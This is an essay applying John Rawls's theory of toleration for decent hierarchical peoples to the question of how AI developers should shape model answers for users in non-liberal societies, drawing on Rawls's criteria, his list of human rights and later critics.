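# Rawls's toleration of decent hierarchical peoples as a model for AI deployed in non-liberal societies

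## Rawls's world of liberal and decent peoples, and why it is applied to AI

Many of the companies that train the leading AI models are based in liberal democracies, but people use those models nearly everywhere. Some users live under governments that reject the basic liberal idea that all citizens have the same rights whatever their sex or religion. A woman in such a country might ask a chatbot whether she should marry outside her faith, or a student might ask for the case against the ruling family. The developer, meaning the company that trains the model and sets its rules of behavior, has to decide whether the answer should follow the company's own norms, the government's, those of most people in the country, or some standard meant to hold for everyone.

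A language model expresses some values even if its developers do nothing to choose them. A search engine points to views that other people have written down, whereas a language model writes the advice itself. As *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) points out, that advice carries assumptions about personal autonomy, family obligation, religious duty and deference to authority. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which reviews research on how similar model outputs are, cites several studies in which models' default answers were closest to the norms of the United States and of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Skewed training data explains part of this.

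In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says it aims for AI that speaks local languages, respects local laws and reflects "cultural norms and values". A month later OpenAI explained that it does not train its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, take nearly the opposite view. They note that current techniques could give a model the values of a single-party state cadre or those of a Silicon Valley techno-optimist, and they want neither. They would require every model to meet the same minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow local variation only above that minimum.

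The American political philosopher John Rawls worked out one middle position for foreign policy between deferring to every government and holding every society to liberal standards. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) argued that liberal societies should accept certain non-liberal societies, which he called decent, as their equals, and should withhold that standing from other non-liberal regimes. This distinction is relevant to AI because someone who draws it can disagree with a society's values, still have a reason to respect them, and say when that respect should end.

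Rawls lectured on the law of peoples at Oxford in February 1993, in a series on human rights, and published the lecture that year as an essay, "The Law of Peoples", a title he reused for the later book. The essay already makes the central argument that a law of peoples requiring every regime to be liberal would fail to express liberalism's own toleration of other reasonable ways of ordering society. But Rawls was never satisfied with the essay, and he rewrote the material, drawing on three seminars he gave at Princeton in 1995. In the book, he changed "well-ordered hierarchical societies" to "decent hierarchical peoples", expanded seven principles to eight, and regrouped three requirements for an acceptable non-liberal society into two criteria.

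### Peoples and states

The actors in the theory are peoples. In §2.1 of the book, Rawls says a liberal people has three features. It has a reasonably just constitutional government that answers to its citizens. Its members share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", a willingness to cooperate with one another and to live under the same government. And it has a moral character, meaning that it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them as long as the others do, even when breaking them would be to its advantage. A decent people has a different kind of government but the same disposition toward other peoples.

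Rawls avoids the word "state" because, in the three centuries after the Thirty Years' War, international law gave states two powers that he thinks nobody should have. They could go to war in pursuit of policy, and they could do as they liked with the population inside their borders. A state in this traditional sense pursues wealth, territory and prestige, and treats fairness to others as optional. A people also has interests (security, territory, the well-being of its members), but it limits them to what it could fairly ask others to accept. Rawls adds an interest from Rousseau, a people's proper self-respect, which rests on its history and achievements and leads it to insist that others recognize it as an equal. Much of his case for toleration depends on this interest.

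In his chapter on *The Law of Peoples* in the book *Rawls*, Samuel Freeman argues that the one necessary element of a people is cooperation under shared political and social institutions. Its members need not share an ethnicity, language or faith. He gives the United States as an example of a people who may be united only by loyalty to a constitution. A developer that tunes its model for Arabic speakers, or for Muslims, has therefore adapted it to a language or a religion, but not yet to a people in Rawls's sense, since speakers of one language live under many governments, only some of which Rawls would call decent.

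### Five types of society

Rawls sorts societies into five types (Introduction and §8.1). Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies that guarantee basic rights, give those rights priority over other goals, and make sure that citizens have the means to use them. Decent peoples do not treat their members as free and equal citizens, but they are peaceful, honor basic human rights, consult their members, and follow an idea of justice that takes everyone's fundamental interests into account. Rawls describes only one kind of decent people in detail, the decent hierarchical people, but leaves room for others. He calls both liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered", and only they belong to the Society of Peoples, his name for the peoples that follow common principles in their dealings with each other.

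Outlaw states refuse to comply with those principles, and well-ordered peoples may defend themselves against these states. Burdened societies need help to become well-ordered because of their history, poverty or social conditions. Benevolent absolutisms honor human rights (in §8.1 Rawls says "most" of them) but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions.

That last type matters for applying the theory to AI because it shows that a non-liberal society is not necessarily decent. A ruler who keeps the population safe and prosperous but never consults it does not run a decent society. Rawls does not support the idea that a company should go along with whatever government is in place.

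### Reasonable pluralism and public reason

Rawls's argument for toleration starts with citizens of a single democracy who disagree about religion and morality. He calls a view that covers much of life, such as Islam, Catholicism or utilitarianism, a comprehensive doctrine. He thinks reasonable people will go on holding incompatible doctrines wherever institutions are free. He calls this the fact of reasonable pluralism, and regards it as the normal result of freedom rather than a failure that better arguments would fix.

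If that is right, citizens cannot settle basic political questions by appealing to the whole truth as each of them sees it. They need reasons that people with different doctrines could share, which Rawls calls public reason. Others must be able to accept these reasons, not just understand them. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited", printed in the same volume as *The Law of Peoples*, he observes that Michael Servetus could understand perfectly well why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. Someone who wants to restrict another citizen's religious liberty must offer reasons which that citizen could reasonably accept as a free and equal person, and Rawls doubts that any exist.

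The demand of public reason binds judges, officials and candidates for office when they deal with fundamental political questions. Rawls also asks ordinary citizens to judge politicians by the same standard. The demand does not bind churches, universities, clubs or the media. A chatbot that helps with homework and family quarrels looks more like a newspaper or a teacher than a court, so public reason cannot simply serve as its code of conduct. That argument would not apply to a model that drafts rulings for a ministry, since that is an official's work.

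In §6.1, Rawls argues that peoples face one another much as citizens do. Their religions and traditions differ even more than those of citizens within one country, so they too need terms that all can share. This rules out some arguments that liberals find natural, such as that human beings have equal worth in the eyes of God or that their moral powers entitle them to rights. A decent people might reject these claims as peculiarly Western, so Rawls's principles neither affirm nor deny them.

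### The original position and the eight principles

Rawls looks for the shared terms through a thought experiment called the original position, in which parties choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing facts that would let them bias the choice in their own favor. He uses it three times, twice for liberal societies and once for decent ones.

In the first run, the parties represent the citizens of one liberal society and choose principles for its main institutions. They do not know which religion or philosophy the people they represent hold, so no party can write its own side's doctrine into the constitution. In the second run, each party represents a whole liberal people. The parties know that conditions in their societies make democracy possible, but not the size of their territory or population, their country's strength, or its resources. The third run does the same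 for decent peoples. Rawls argues in §8.4 that their representatives would adopt the same principles, because decent peoples do not wage aggressive war and their representatives want security and independence, care about the human rights and the good of those they represent, and see the benefits of trade.

Rawls does not apply the original position to a decent people's own constitution, because the domestic version treats citizens as equals and a decent hierarchical society does not see its members that way. His theory therefore allows inequality within some peoples while treating all of these peoples as equals of one another. Freeman reports that liberal critics object to this and ask why Rawls does not put all the world's individuals into one global original position. Freeman replies that Rawls was addressing a different question, which was how independent peoples should conduct themselves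 toward one another.

The principles themselves, which Rawls lists in §4.1, are mostly familiar from international law:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. Peoples keep their treaties and their other promises.
3. Peoples stand as equals, and each takes part in making any agreement that binds it.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may fight in self-defense and for no other reason.
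6. Peoples honor human rights.
7. Peoples observe limits on how they fight.
8. Peoples assist societies whose conditions prevent a just or decent regime.

The parties start from this list rather than choosing it from among rival theories. They see no reason to depart from it, but argue over how to interpret it. They reject utilitarianism early, because no people would agree in advance to bear hardships whenever another people stood to gain more. The principles also limit one another. For example, a government's grave violations of human rights can override the ban on intervention. The sixth principle matters most for AI because it restricts what a government may do to its own population, and therefore presumably what a developer may help it do.

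Rawls says that the book works out the foreign policy of a liberal people. He considers the standpoint of decent peoples to check that this policy is reasonable from their side too, not to prescribe a constitution to them. A liberal people therefore uses the theory to guide its own conduct, and a developer writing rules for its model is in roughly the same position.

### What toleration requires

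Rawls uses "tolerate" in a stronger sense than the everyday one of putting up with something. In §7.1, he says that tolerating a non-liberal people means refraining from military, economic or diplomatic sanctions intended to make it change its ways. It also means recognizing that people as an equal member in good standing of the Society of Peoples, with rights and obligations, including the duty to give other peoples public reasons for its actions.

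A developer can refrain from imposing sanctions on a society without treating it as an equal. For example, a model might be freely available in a decent society but answer every question about local family law with a lecture on how backward the law is. Nobody would have imposed a sanction, but the developer would hardly have treated the society as an equal.

Although Rawls recognizes decent peoples, he concedes in §7.3 that a world containing them is not fully just by liberal principles, and he says plainly that he thinks liberal democracy superior. Freeman holds that Rawls also never gave up the belief that every society has a duty to reform itself until it meets liberal standards of justice. Rawls was asking what liberals may do about a society that has not met them. Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, accordingly reads the book as primarily a theory of international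 peace and stability, and only secondarily a theory of justice. If she is right, much of the argument depends on the dangers of conflict between organized societies, and it is uncertain how much of that applies to a company and its chatbot.

### From foreign policy to AI

Rawls's better-known work, on justice within a liberal society, has also been applied to AI. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) argues that AI now shapes society's basic institutions, so egalitarian principles of justice apply to its role in them. But those principles presuppose citizens who regard one another as free and equal, so judging AI outside liberal societies requires Rawls's international theory or something like it.

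The same philosopher, Iason Gabriel, had tried that approach two years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, they would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, given reasonable pluralism, and building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He then borrows from *The Law of Peoples* the idea that non-liberal societies may have their own principles of justice, and suggests aligning an AI system with the principles endorsed by the society in which it operates, "so long as these principles command the right kind of support".

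Gabriel doubts that this can be the whole answer, for three reasons. First, some local conceptions of justice are oppressive, and controlling a territory does not give a government the right to decide how AI is used there. Second, societies with decent but different principles still come into conflict, so aligning AI country by country could reproduce those conflicts. Third, AI may be hard to divide up by country, much as the internet kept its original design features despite government efforts to localize it. Later evidence gives the third doubt some support. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese-made models tend to reinforce American values even though the Chinese government has directed developers to follow "socialist core values". If a government with that much power over its own companies has not obtained the values it asked for, a foreign developer should not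 assume that it can supply them on request.

Rawls has most to offer on the first doubt, but Gabriel reads him rather loosely here. Gabriel describes non-liberal societies as resting on an "internal overlapping consensus", an agreement that people with different outlooks each endorse for their own reasons. Rawls does not require that of a decent people. Its idea of justice may come straight from one religion, and it earns toleration by keeping the peace, honoring human rights, and hearing and answering its members' objections. These conditions partly specify "the right kind of support", which Gabriel leaves open.

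Gabriel turns instead to universal human rights as a standard for AI everywhere. He admits that rights against violence and interference, which are widely accepted, give a model little guidance. Rights to goods and services give more, but there is less agreement on them. Rawls's list of human rights is also short, but he requires a government to consult its people as well. A government that never abused its people could pass a human rights test, but it would not meet Rawls's standard if it never consulted them.

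## The criteria a decent society must meet

Rawls lists his conditions for a decent hierarchical society in §8.2 of *The Law of Peoples*. The society must have peaceful aims abroad. Its law must secure human rights and impose real moral duties on the people who live under it, and its officials must believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that the law follows a common good idea of justice. A society can meet these conditions without being a liberal democracy, though a liberal democracy would also meet them. Rawls introduces the duty to consult in §9.1 as part of what a common good idea of justice involves, rather than as a separate condition.

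### Peaceful aims

A decent society pursues its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. Its religion or philosophy may shape its government and policies. The society may seek influence abroad, as long as it respects the independence of other societies and their religious and civil liberties. A government could therefore qualify as decent if it sent missionaries to a neighboring country, but not if it armed their converts. Rawls contrasts such a society with the leading European states during the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. He also expects the society's doctrine to support its peaceful conduct, so a government that kept the peace only because its army was weak would presumably not qualify.

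Outsiders can check this condition fairly easily, because wars and treaties are public. As Förster notes, an aggressive regime is still an outlaw state in Rawls's scheme even if it perfectly honors the rights of its own population.

### Law that secures rights and imposes duties

The legal system must secure a short list of human rights for everyone, including rights to life, liberty and personal property. Rawls argues that no system of social cooperation can exist without these rights, and that where a government regularly violates them, only command by force remains. His example is a slave society, where slaves work because someone will hurt them if they stop. Rawls does not count this as cooperation, even if the economy is orderly and productive.

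The law must also impose "bona fide moral duties and obligations" on everyone in the territory. People must be able to see its requirements as things they ought to do under their society's idea of justice, not merely as orders backed by penalties. The society must therefore regard its members as able to tell right from wrong and take part in social life. But in public life it may treat them first as members of a group, such as a guild or a religious community, with the duties of membership.

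Obedience alone does not show that a society meets this condition, since slaves obey too. Better evidence would be that people keep the law when nobody is watching, or that they criticize officials for breaking it, because that criticism makes sense only if they think the law binds officials as well.

Rawls argues that a slave society has no decent system of law. He says in a footnote that he does not want to go further and argue that the American South before the Civil War had no system of law at all.

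### Officials' good faith

Judges and other officials must hold a "sincere and not unreasonable belief" in the law, which means that they must actually believe in it and that their belief must fit the facts. An official who honestly thought that the law protected everyone, while the government systematically violated human rights, would fail the second condition. Rawls says that officials show their good faith by defending the law publicly in the courts. He adds that laws resting on force alone are grounds for rebellion.

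Rawls adapted this requirement from *A Theory of Law* (1984) by the American legal philosopher Philip Soper. *Obligation and Mutual Respect* (Fischer 1985), a review of the book, introduces Soper's problem by comparing a mugger with a tax collector. Both take people's money under threat, yet most people think they have some reason besides fear to obey the tax collector. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined law as orders backed by threats, which leaves no difference between the two. H. L. A. Hart required officials to accept the rules they enforce, but allowed them to do so out of pure self-interest, which in Soper's view still fails to distinguish them from the mugger. Requiring the law to be just would distinguish them, but it would also mean that people had no obligation to obey an unjust law that officials sincerely believed was just.

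Soper's solution is that officials must claim in good faith that the law serves the common good, though they may be wrong. As long as having some legal system is better than having none, their good faith gives people a reason to obey, though other reasons can outweigh it. He compares this to a family, in which a child owes some deference to parents who are honestly trying to look after everyone, even when they decide badly.

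According to the entry *Soper, Philip* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, Rawls follows Soper on when legal systems impose real duties but does not define legal systems. He wanted to avoid the long dispute over what counts as law, so he treats good faith as a condition of decency, and a government without it may still have laws.

Fischer doubts that a ruler's sincerity can matter so much. He imagines one ruler who maintains apartheid for his own benefit and admits that it is wrong, and another who sincerely thinks it justified while knowing that it severely harms black people. He asks why a black subject would owe the sincere ruler any more than the cynical one. Fischer grants that subjects might have some reason to obey a third ruler, who honestly believes that apartheid benefits everyone, including black people. A fourth ruler favors certain classes, thinks this is justified, and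 correctly believes that it causes nobody excessive hardship. Fischer thinks this ruler plainly has a legal system, so officials need not believe that the law benefits every group. He suggests that they must believe it is morally justified and does not severely burden any class.

Rawls can handle these cases more easily than Soper because he does not rely on sincerity alone. All the apartheid rulers violate human rights, and the one who thinks that apartheid benefits everyone also holds an unreasonable belief. The ruler who favors some classes without seriously harming the others could meet Rawls's criteria, because a common good idea of justice must take account of everyone's fundamental interests but need not benefit everyone equally. But if the human rights requirement already excludes the worst cases, it is less clear what the good faith requirement adds.

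### Common good and common aim

In §9.1 Rawls distinguishes a common good idea of justice from a common aim, which is what a society as a whole tries to achieve, such as greater piety or faster economic growth. Some societies have no common aim, only what he calls "special priorities." In either case, a decent society may pursue its goals only within the limits set by its consultation procedure, which protects its members' rights and important interests.

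Suppose a government wants to industrialize by building a dam that would flood a valley where a minority lives. If officials argue only that the dam will raise national output, they appeal to a common aim. A common good idea of justice would also require them to hear the valley's representatives, consider what its people would lose, and explain how the decision takes account of their fundamental interests. Similarly, a government that asks an AI developer to change its model for the sake of national unity has named an aim but has not yet shown that the change is fair to the people it affects.

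On Rawls's account, liberal societies also have an idea of the common good, which is to achieve political justice for all citizens over time and to preserve the free culture that justice allows.

### Two invented societies

Merova and Tolmer are two imaginary kingdoms. Neither threatens its neighbors. Both reserve high office for followers of the official religion, let other believers worship in peace, and honor every human right on Rawls's list. Both have assemblies that represent farmers, herders, traders and religious minorities. They also have the same water law, which gives the crown first claim on the rivers in dry years.

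In Merova, ministers and judges believe the law is necessary because the crown keeps the grain reserve that feeds everyone during a drought. When the herders' assembly complains that its wells are running low, a court asks the ministry for its figures, finds them out of date, and orders a larger allowance for the herders.

Tolmer's ministers defend the law in almost the same words. But they and the judges know that the reserve needs only half the water and that the rest goes to the royal family's orchards. When the herders complain, they promptly receive a polite reply that the ministers drafted before the assembly met. The herders still have enough water to live on.

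Merova meets the criteria. Tolmer fails on officials' good faith, and someone who looked only at its visible institutions and rights record would find no other failure. But if one follows Soper closely, Tolmer also fails to impose real duties. He holds that good faith is part of what turns commands into obligations, so the water law would not morally bind the herders. Tolmer's consultation is also a pretense, which probably makes it one of Rawls's benevolent absolutisms.

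This matters even if both populations enjoy the same rights, partly because Merova's officials will correct a mistake when someone points it out, while Tolmer's herders are safe only as long as the royal family can get what it wants without hurting them.

### Whether an outsider can verify sincerity

Tolmer is easy to judge only because the example includes its ministers' private thoughts, which a foreign government or an AI company would not have access to. Soper thought that public discussion helps to show whether officials are honest, particularly since people deceive themselves so easily. Fischer replies that a sincere person may refuse to discuss his beliefs, and that the sincere defender of apartheid could listen to every objection without changing his mind. Tolmer's ministers show that insincere officials can take part in discussion too.

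A further difficulty is that judges often deny that they must endorse the rules they apply, as *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out in its review of Soper's later book, *The Ethics of Deference*. Rawls's requirement is more plausible if it concerns the legal system as a whole, so that a judge can dislike a particular law and still meet the requirement.

When Förster looked for real societies that came close to Rawls's idea of decency, she tried to measure whether officials believed in the system. An earlier attempt by the political scientist Michael Doyle covered eight countries but had entries on this point for only three, and those concerned trials, basic needs and torture. Förster considered judicial independence, but judges appointed by a ruler will probably support the system anyway. Corruption and fair trials were no better as indicators. Corruption can result from low pay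 or obligations to relatives, and a judge can follow the correct procedure without believing in the system. She suggested that general respect for human rights might be the best available indicator.

That is a sensible choice for a survey, but it would give Merova and Tolmer the same score, so the good faith requirement would add nothing to the human rights requirement. Outsiders could do somewhat better by looking for signs of bad faith, such as secret rules, different reasons given to different audiences, or punishment for asking questions. Such signs can justify ruling a government out, but their absence is only weak evidence of good faith.

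Rawls makes the problem worse by leaving freedom of expression and peaceful assembly off his list of human rights. *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples* (Shang, 2021) argues that repressive regimes could therefore pass as decent. If Tolmer's newspapers cannot report on the orchards, foreigners are unlikely to hear about them.

### Why there is no definition of decency

Rawls says in §8.3 that there is no definition of decency from which his criteria follow. "We give it meaning by how we use it," he writes. He sets out the criteria, explains them, and leaves readers to judge whether a people that meets them deserves good standing. He conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would say yes, though not all. In §12.2 he adds that he does not deduce decency from a theory of practical reason either, and that it has no list of necessary and sufficient conditions. Some conditions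 are still necessary, since a society that violates human rights cannot be decent (§10.2), but they do not form a complete list that would decide every case.

So a critic can understand the word "decent" correctly and still think that Merova does not deserve equal standing, because it reserves high office for one religion. To answer that critic, Rawls would have to give his reasons for toleration.

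Rawls calls decency a weaker idea than reasonableness because it covers less. Reasonable citizens offer fair terms to one another as equals and accept that people can reason well and still disagree. Decency does not require equal terms among a society's members. The legal scholar Mortimer Sellers (2000), in a review of *The Law of Peoples*, objects that this lets governments count as decent abroad although they are not reasonable at home. He thinks liberals should openly condemn states that disenfranchise their people, even when prudence requires tolerating them.

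Rawls calls the religious or philosophical doctrine behind a decent society "not fully unreasonable" if it allows some liberty of conscience, but not full liberty (§9.2). A fully reasonable doctrine allows full and equal liberty of conscience, while a fully unreasonable one denies it entirely. Merova's religion is not fully unreasonable because it gives its followers privileges but lets others worship in peace. The category would exclude a religion whose authorities jailed people for praying differently.

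Rawls requires a "sufficient measure" of liberty of conscience but does not say exactly how much is sufficient. He insists that no religion be persecuted and that people be free to emigrate, which still leaves a wide range of permissible arrangements. A society could arguably meet the requirement if its doctrine excluded minorities only from the highest court, or if it excluded them from teaching as well.

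## The human rights a decent society must honor

Liberty of conscience is one of several rights that Rawls expects every society to secure, whether or not it is liberal. In §10.1 of *The Law of Peoples* he calls them "a special class of urgent rights" and distinguishes them from the much longer list that citizens have in a constitutional democracy. Between them, §8.2 and §10.1 name the following:

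- life, including security and the means of subsistence
- freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation
- enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought, though not necessarily equal liberty
- personal property
- formal equality, which means that the law treats similar cases similarly
- the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide

The right to life includes a right to subsistence. In a footnote, Rawls agrees with Henry Shue and R. J. Vincent that subsistence includes a minimum of economic security, since people with no means can make little use of their liberties. Formal equality requires only that the law treat similar cases similarly. It does not settle which differences between people the law may take into account, so a law that bars every member of a minority faith from becoming a judge meets the requirement if officials apply it without exceptions.

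*Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples* (Katzer 2022) compares the list with ius cogens, the small body of international law that no state may set aside. Lawyers disagree about its exact content but commonly include bans on genocide, slavery, torture and apartheid. Rawls's list is more than a bare minimum because it adds liberty of conscience and personal property.

A liberal people can accept these rights because its citizens already have them, along with many others. A decent people that sees persons first as members of groups can accept them because, as Rawls argues in §8.3, its members need these rights to carry out their duties. A guild member whom others could enslave or rob at will, for example, could hardly fulfill his duties to the guild.

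### Unequal liberty of conscience and the right to leave

Under §9.2, a decent society's official religion may have final authority over some questions of policy, and the state may keep members of other religions out of certain positions. But the state must not persecute any religion or deny its followers the civic and social conditions they need to practice it "in peace and without fear". A government that never arrested worshippers but let mobs burn down their temple would presumably fail this test. Rawls refers to Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which she once called the liberalism of "permanent minorities". People in a permanent minority cannot expect to govern, so they most need safety from those who do.

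Rawls includes the right to emigrate because a decent society may grant religious liberty unequally, and he asks such a society to help emigrants when it can. Critics could object that a right to leave is useless if no other country has to let the emigrant in. Rawls replies that many rights depend on someone else's cooperation, such as the right to marry or to invite people home.

I find this comparison unconvincing.

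A dissenter whom every country turns away is worse off than someone whose marriage proposal is refused, because she stays under the law she wanted to escape. Article 14 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) would not help her, because it gives everyone the right to seek asylum from persecution, and a decent society by definition does not persecute its minorities. Rawls says that the right to emigrate must not be "merely formal" for religious minorities, but he leaves open how far this right extends.

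### The three roles of human rights

In §10.2 Rawls gives these rights three roles. Honoring them is necessary, but not sufficient, for a society to count as decent. If a society honors them, other peoples cannot justifiably intervene in it by force, which for Rawls includes economic and diplomatic sanctions as well as war. The rights also limit how far peoples may differ. They bind every society, including outlaw states, even where nobody in power accepts them (§10.3).

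Other peoples therefore must not invade or interfere with a benevolent absolutism that honors all these rights, even though it is not decent. But they do not have to treat it as an equal.

Philosophers disagree about whether violating the rights always gives other peoples a reason to use force. John Tasioulas thinks that on Rawls's view it does, at least in principle, if the violations are extensive and persistent. Katzer points out that Rawls says only that other peoples may not use force against a society that honors the rights. It does not follow that they may use force when any one of the rights is violated. Katzer doubts that Rawls would support invading a country so that people there could practice a particular religion. His reading fits §10.3, where Rawls says that violators deserve condemnation and reserves sanctions and intervention for grave cases.

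One of the better reasons for keeping Rawls's list of human rights short is that violating them can justify foreign intervention by force. This reason applies less to AI developers, who have no military power, and a model's refusal affects a government far less than a sanction would. A developer might therefore reasonably refuse to help violate rights that no foreign government should use force to protect.

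### Footnote 23 and the Universal Declaration

Rawls's list looks much longer in footnote 23 of §10, where he sorts some articles of the Universal Declaration into groups.

| Articles | Content | Rawls's classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All people are born free and equal in dignity and rights | A liberal aspiration |
| 2 | The Declaration's rights apply without distinction of any kind | None given |
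| 3 to 18 | Life, liberty, fair trials, privacy, movement, asylum, marriage, property, religion and others | Human rights proper |
| 19 to 21 | Expression, assembly, association and political participation | None given |
| 22 and 23 | Social security, work and equal pay | Rights that presuppose particular institutions |
| 24 to 30 | Leisure, living standards, education, culture and general provisions | None given |

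He adds a further class of rights that obviously follow from human rights proper, and gives the conventions against genocide and apartheid as examples.

Several of Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights require more equality than a decent society has to provide. Article 7 entitles everyone to equal protection of the law without discrimination. Article 16 gives men and women equal rights "as to marriage, during marriage and at its dissolution", and lets them marry without restrictions of race, nationality or religion. Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion and to teach it in public. A state could deny both freedoms while leaving every existing congregation alone.

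Article 7 also forbids discrimination "in violation of this Declaration", so its scope depends on articles that Rawls left out. Article 21 gives everyone a right of equal access to public service, so a law that reserved high office for one religion would seem to violate Article 7. The imaginary kingdom of Merova would then fail the human rights test because of an arrangement Rawls expressly permits.

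The footnote also differs from the main text in other ways. Rawls counts subsistence as part of the right to life, but the right to food and housing is in Article 25, outside the range he names. His list mentions only personal property, whereas Article 17 also covers jointly owned property.

In a footnote, Rawls counts Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration as human rights proper "pending certain questions of interpretation", which allows for weaker readings. Article 7 could require only that courts apply the law impartially, and Article 18 could protect everyone's worship without giving every religion the same privileges. These readings fit §8.2 and §9.2, which explicitly allow unequal religious liberty and should probably take precedence over a footnote.

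Article 16 is harder to weaken because it spells out the equality it requires. There is also less reason to weaken it, since nothing in the main text says that a decent society may give wives fewer rights than husbands. On this reading, a decent society could reserve its highest offices for one religion but could not let only husbands seek a divorce. This would affect what a model should tell a wife who asks about her rights.

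Articles 19 to 21 raise a different problem, because Rawls does not say why he leaves them out. Cuffaro (2007), in *Which Rights are Basic Rights?*, warns against treating every omission as a rejection, since Rawls discusses the Declaration only in a footnote. Cuffaro suggests that Rawls might accept the part of Article 21 on equal access to public service, but not the parts on elections. The suggestion about public service seems wrong, because Rawls lets a state deny certain positions to religious minorities. His position on free expression is less clear. He requires a decent government to hear dissent, but that is not a general right to publish, and the difference matters when a government asks a developer to censor its model.

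### Whether the list is too short

Audard (2006) points out in *Peace or Justice?* that critics object to the list for opposite reasons. Cosmopolitans, who think principles of justice should apply directly to individuals worldwide, say it excuses too many restrictions on freedom. Relativists such as John Gray think even this short list may impose a Western standard on everyone else.

The cosmopolitans have had more influence on the debate. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, suspected that cosmopolitans would differ from Rawls on human rights more than Rawls supposed. Buchanan (2010), in *The Egalitarianism of Human Rights*, calls Rawls's account "deeply revisionist and controversial though fragmentary". In a 2004 book, Buchanan imagined a society that keeps a hereditary caste barely above subsistence. Its women receive no education, take no part in politics and may hardly leave the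 house. He argued that, by Rawls's list, this society appears to violate nobody's human rights.

Cuffaro answers him by citing footnote 23. Article 13 gives everyone freedom of movement, so the society may not confine women to their homes, and its treatment of them would probably violate Article 16 too. He also argues that freedom of thought presupposes at least some education, and that Rawls's idea of subsistence includes economic security.

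This reply works well against the confinement of women and fairly well against the caste's poverty. It is weaker on education, which has its own article outside the range Rawls accepts, and it does not address political exclusion, for which Rawls would have to rely on the duty to consult. It also leaves the caste itself in place. Rawls's ban on forced occupation would stop the state from tying people to their parents' trade, but not obviously from closing better trades to them.

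In *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law*, Tesón (1995) criticized Rawls's 1993 essay partly for not protecting free speech. He found it ironic that Rawls had first given it as a lecture for Amnesty International, which would be "largely out of business" if governments adopted his principles, because its main work was to free peaceful dissenters from prison. This criticism is too strong if applied to Rawls's later book, because the human rights listed in its footnote 23 include Article 9 of the Universal Declaration, which forbids arbitrary arrest. But if a law banned criticism of the ruler, and a court convicted a journalist under it after a fair trial, Amnesty would have difficulty showing that the conviction violated any right on Rawls's list.

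Tesón also argues that people need democracy to protect their other rights. He grants that one can imagine an enlightened despot who respects human rights, but says that this "has never occurred in practice". Rawls partly accepts the argument. In §10.1 he writes that if history and social theory show that hierarchical regimes are always or nearly always oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made". He is asking whether a decent society is conceivable and whether liberals should tolerate one if it existed. Cuffaro adds that Rawls never called his list of human rights final, so a right to democracy could be added if experience showed that the other rights depended on democracy. An AI developer deals with existing governments and needs to know how they behave, while a philosopher can leave that question open.

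### Why the list stops where it does

Some of Rawls's defenders deny that he wanted to shorten the lists in human rights treaties. According to David Reidy, Rawls names only the rights that bind a state whether or not it has agreed to them, and states may accept further rights by treaty. Katzer replies that treaties are less voluntary than this suggests. Governments press one another to sign, and some consider human rights when they distribute aid. Rawls objects even to mild pressure of this kind when its purpose is to make a decent people more liberal.

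Samuel Freeman defends Rawls's list of human rights as the rights that social cooperation requires. Katzer accepts that this explains why these rights are on the list, but argues that it doesn't explain why others should be left off. He also examines Rawls's claim that a longer list would be parochial. Being parochial most plausibly means applying your own tradition to everyone without thinking critically about it, so liberals who had considered the arguments carefully could favor a longer list without being parochial.

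Katzer thinks the best justification is the value of self-determination. People are attached to their own political institutions, and outsiders should respect that attachment as long as the institutions protect the good of everyone who lives under them. Rawls's list of rights, along with his other criteria, sets out what institutions must do to meet that condition. But Katzer sees a gap in this argument too. Self-determination usually means freedom from coercion, and states can declare that everyone has a right to free speech without forcing anyone to respect it. Rawls would have to show that even this gentler pressure wrongs a decent people.

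Herr (2022), in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, offers another reason not to extend Rawls's list of human rights. She argues that it contains the rights that liberal and decent peoples can each support from within their own moral or religious doctrines. Peoples might reluctantly comply with a longer list, but only until the balance of power changed. She therefore rejects Joshua Cohen's view that Rawls simply wanted human rights to have little content.

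Herr tests this claim on Islam, drawing on the legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl. Classical Muslim jurists protected five "necessities" (religion, life, intellect, lineage or honor, and property), and the Qur'an says that there is no compulsion in religion. Herr admits that no core Islamic text contains a doctrine of human rights and that Islamic law has historically condoned violations of them. She argues that modern interpreters can find support for Rawls's list in Islamic values, but she does not claim that Muslim governments have generally honored it.

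She also responds to Buchanan's suggestion that women in such societies may accept their position because they have been "brainwashed". Her counterexamples are Islamist women who teach religion in Egypt and Morocco. Those in Morocco also argue from scripture for a larger public role. These examples show that a woman can reject liberal ideas of autonomy and still think for herself, but they don't represent women who want to leave the movement or the faith.

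Peter Jones objects that an overlapping consensus would leave very few rights, since it can include only what everyone accepts. Herr replies that only peoples with acceptable doctrines take part. This keeps the list from shrinking, but only by excluding those who would reject some of the rights on it. David Miller objects that rights based on personal autonomy would drop out, and Herr agrees but does not consider this a weakness.

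Herr's evidence suggests that the consensus could include more rights than Rawls's list. In her account, Abou El Fadl derives freedom of expression, assembly and conscience from the value that Islam places on the human intellect. If a modern reinterpretation is enough to establish Islamic support for Rawls's rights, it should be enough for these too. Herr leaves Buddhist, Confucian and Hindu peoples for later study, so her evidence does not settle whether a consensus among all decent peoples could include free expression.

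## Consultation and dissent in a decent society

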